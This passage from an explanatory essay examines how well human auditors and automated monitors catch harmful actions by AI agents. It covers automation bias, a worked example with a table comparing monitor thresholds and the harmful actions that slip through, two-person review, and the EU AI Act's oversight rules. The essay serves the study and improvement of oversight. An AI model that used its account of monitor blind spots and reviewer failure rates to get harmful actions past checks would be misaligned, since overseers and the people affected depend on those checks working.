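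Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose practice, but evidence of lasting harm to people who oversee agents is limited. It includes developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which involved no oversight. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session, but this is consistent with fatigue, which a break might cure. Mitchell and colleagues have also not tested their proposals as a package, and some have mixed results when tested separately. For example, judging before seeing the AI's output did not help the physicians who used the failing heart-sound AI.

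Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly argues that having a person in a government agency's process does not guarantee human judgement, particularly when the agency introduces AI to save time. In his own research, help that gave people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and making sure they can override it in practice as well as on paper.

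A third approach is to have people make fewer decisions and take longer over each one. Mitchell and colleagues support this too, since they treat expert attention as scarce and would limit what agents may do without approval. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. An organisation could therefore combine all three approaches.

Suppose the monitor in the worked example had a higher threshold for flagging, so that it flagged 80 of the harmful actions instead of 90, but only 0.1% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. It would miss 10 more harmful actions, but auditors would have only 1,080 actions to review, about 1 in 13 of them harmful. In the same 93 hours, they could spend more than five minutes on each.

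| | Original monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged actions that are harmful | 1 in 112 | about 1 in 13 |
| Time per action in 93 hours | 33 seconds | 310 seconds |

With the stricter monitor, 10 more harmful actions never reach the auditors. If the auditors caught 58% of the harmful actions that reached them before, they would now have to catch 65% to stop the same number. That seems achievable because they would have nearly ten times as much time per action and a higher share of the actions would be harmful, although extra time does little if the record they review lacks the relevant facts. If they were already catching 95%, they would stop fewer harmful actions with the stricter monitor even if they caught every one that reached them.

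Organisations can also choose which actions people review based on their possible consequences instead of how suspicious they look. For example, they might require a person to approve every irreversible payment above a certain size. This catches some harmful actions that a monitor would not flag, but it works only if such payments are rare enough for the reviewer to examine each one properly.

### Would trained auditors do better?

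Defenders of human audit can fairly object that trained auditors with enough time and the right incentives are not comparable to users clicking through prompts. A user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish a task, whereas an auditor only has to audit. Some of the best evidence for this objection is that the complacency effect disappeared in the flight simulator when monitoring was the only task.

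Airport security also shows what an organised system can do. Screeners receive training, regular tests and feedback, and they found 88% of projected threats at the airport studied. At that rate, auditors would stop 79 of the 90 flagged harmful actions in the example. The testers in Anthropic's study had nothing of their own at risk and, as far as the company's account shows, no comparable preparation for catching dangerous commands.

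But training doesn't remove the difficulty. The radiologists who missed 30% of the planted cancers had between five and 30 years of experience and believed they were assessing real patients. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that professional screeners miss rare targets too. Time and money don't always help either. Recchia and colleagues' paid freelancers became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them.

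Auditors also don't know what the user wanted. Even a careful auditor may not realise that a request to tidy a folder was not meant to include last year's accounts. The auditor's screen has to supply that context, or the auditor has to be able to ask the user.

None of the experiments on agents' actions tested professional auditors working on flagged actions for weeks, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well they could do. The 88% comes from a different task with partly recognisable fakes. Organisations that rely on auditors would do better to plant realistic errors about as often as real ones occur and measure what share their own auditors catch.

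### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

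High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent used for ordinary software development would usually not be.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

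Suppose two auditors in the worked example each catch 75.8% of harmful actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are unrelated, they will stop 85 of the 90 flagged harmful actions instead of 68. They will also need about 186 hours. If their false rejections are unrelated too, they will reject about 26% of the harmless actions instead of 14%.

Real pairs may gain much less. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence on second readers mixed. In the flight simulator, two-person crews watching the same display made about as many errors as people working alone. The Act's requirement that people verify an identification separately is therefore important, but both people can still defer to the system if each sees its proposed match before looking for differences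 between the faces.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the wrong party, the provider, or at least on too few parties. The bias occurs at the deployer's workplace and depends on motivation and how the work is organised, as well as on the system's design. A provider can put a warning in the manual but can't control how many cases a reviewer must finish in an hour. The deployer controls this, but its duty under Article 26 concerns the overseer's competence and doesn't mention automation bias.

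They also question whether awareness is the right requirement, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself. They propose that the technical standards detailing the Act's requirements refer to current research on how people work with AI. The published version of their article calls for holding both providers and deployers accountable.

They also identify a problem with enforcement. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Seeded errors could partly solve this, because a regulator could ask for an organisation's catch rate and false rejection rate without proving bias in any single case. This would suit face identification, where an organisation can plant false matches. It would be much harder to do when overseers judge whether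 an asylum seeker's account is credible, because even experts may disagree about what counts as an error.
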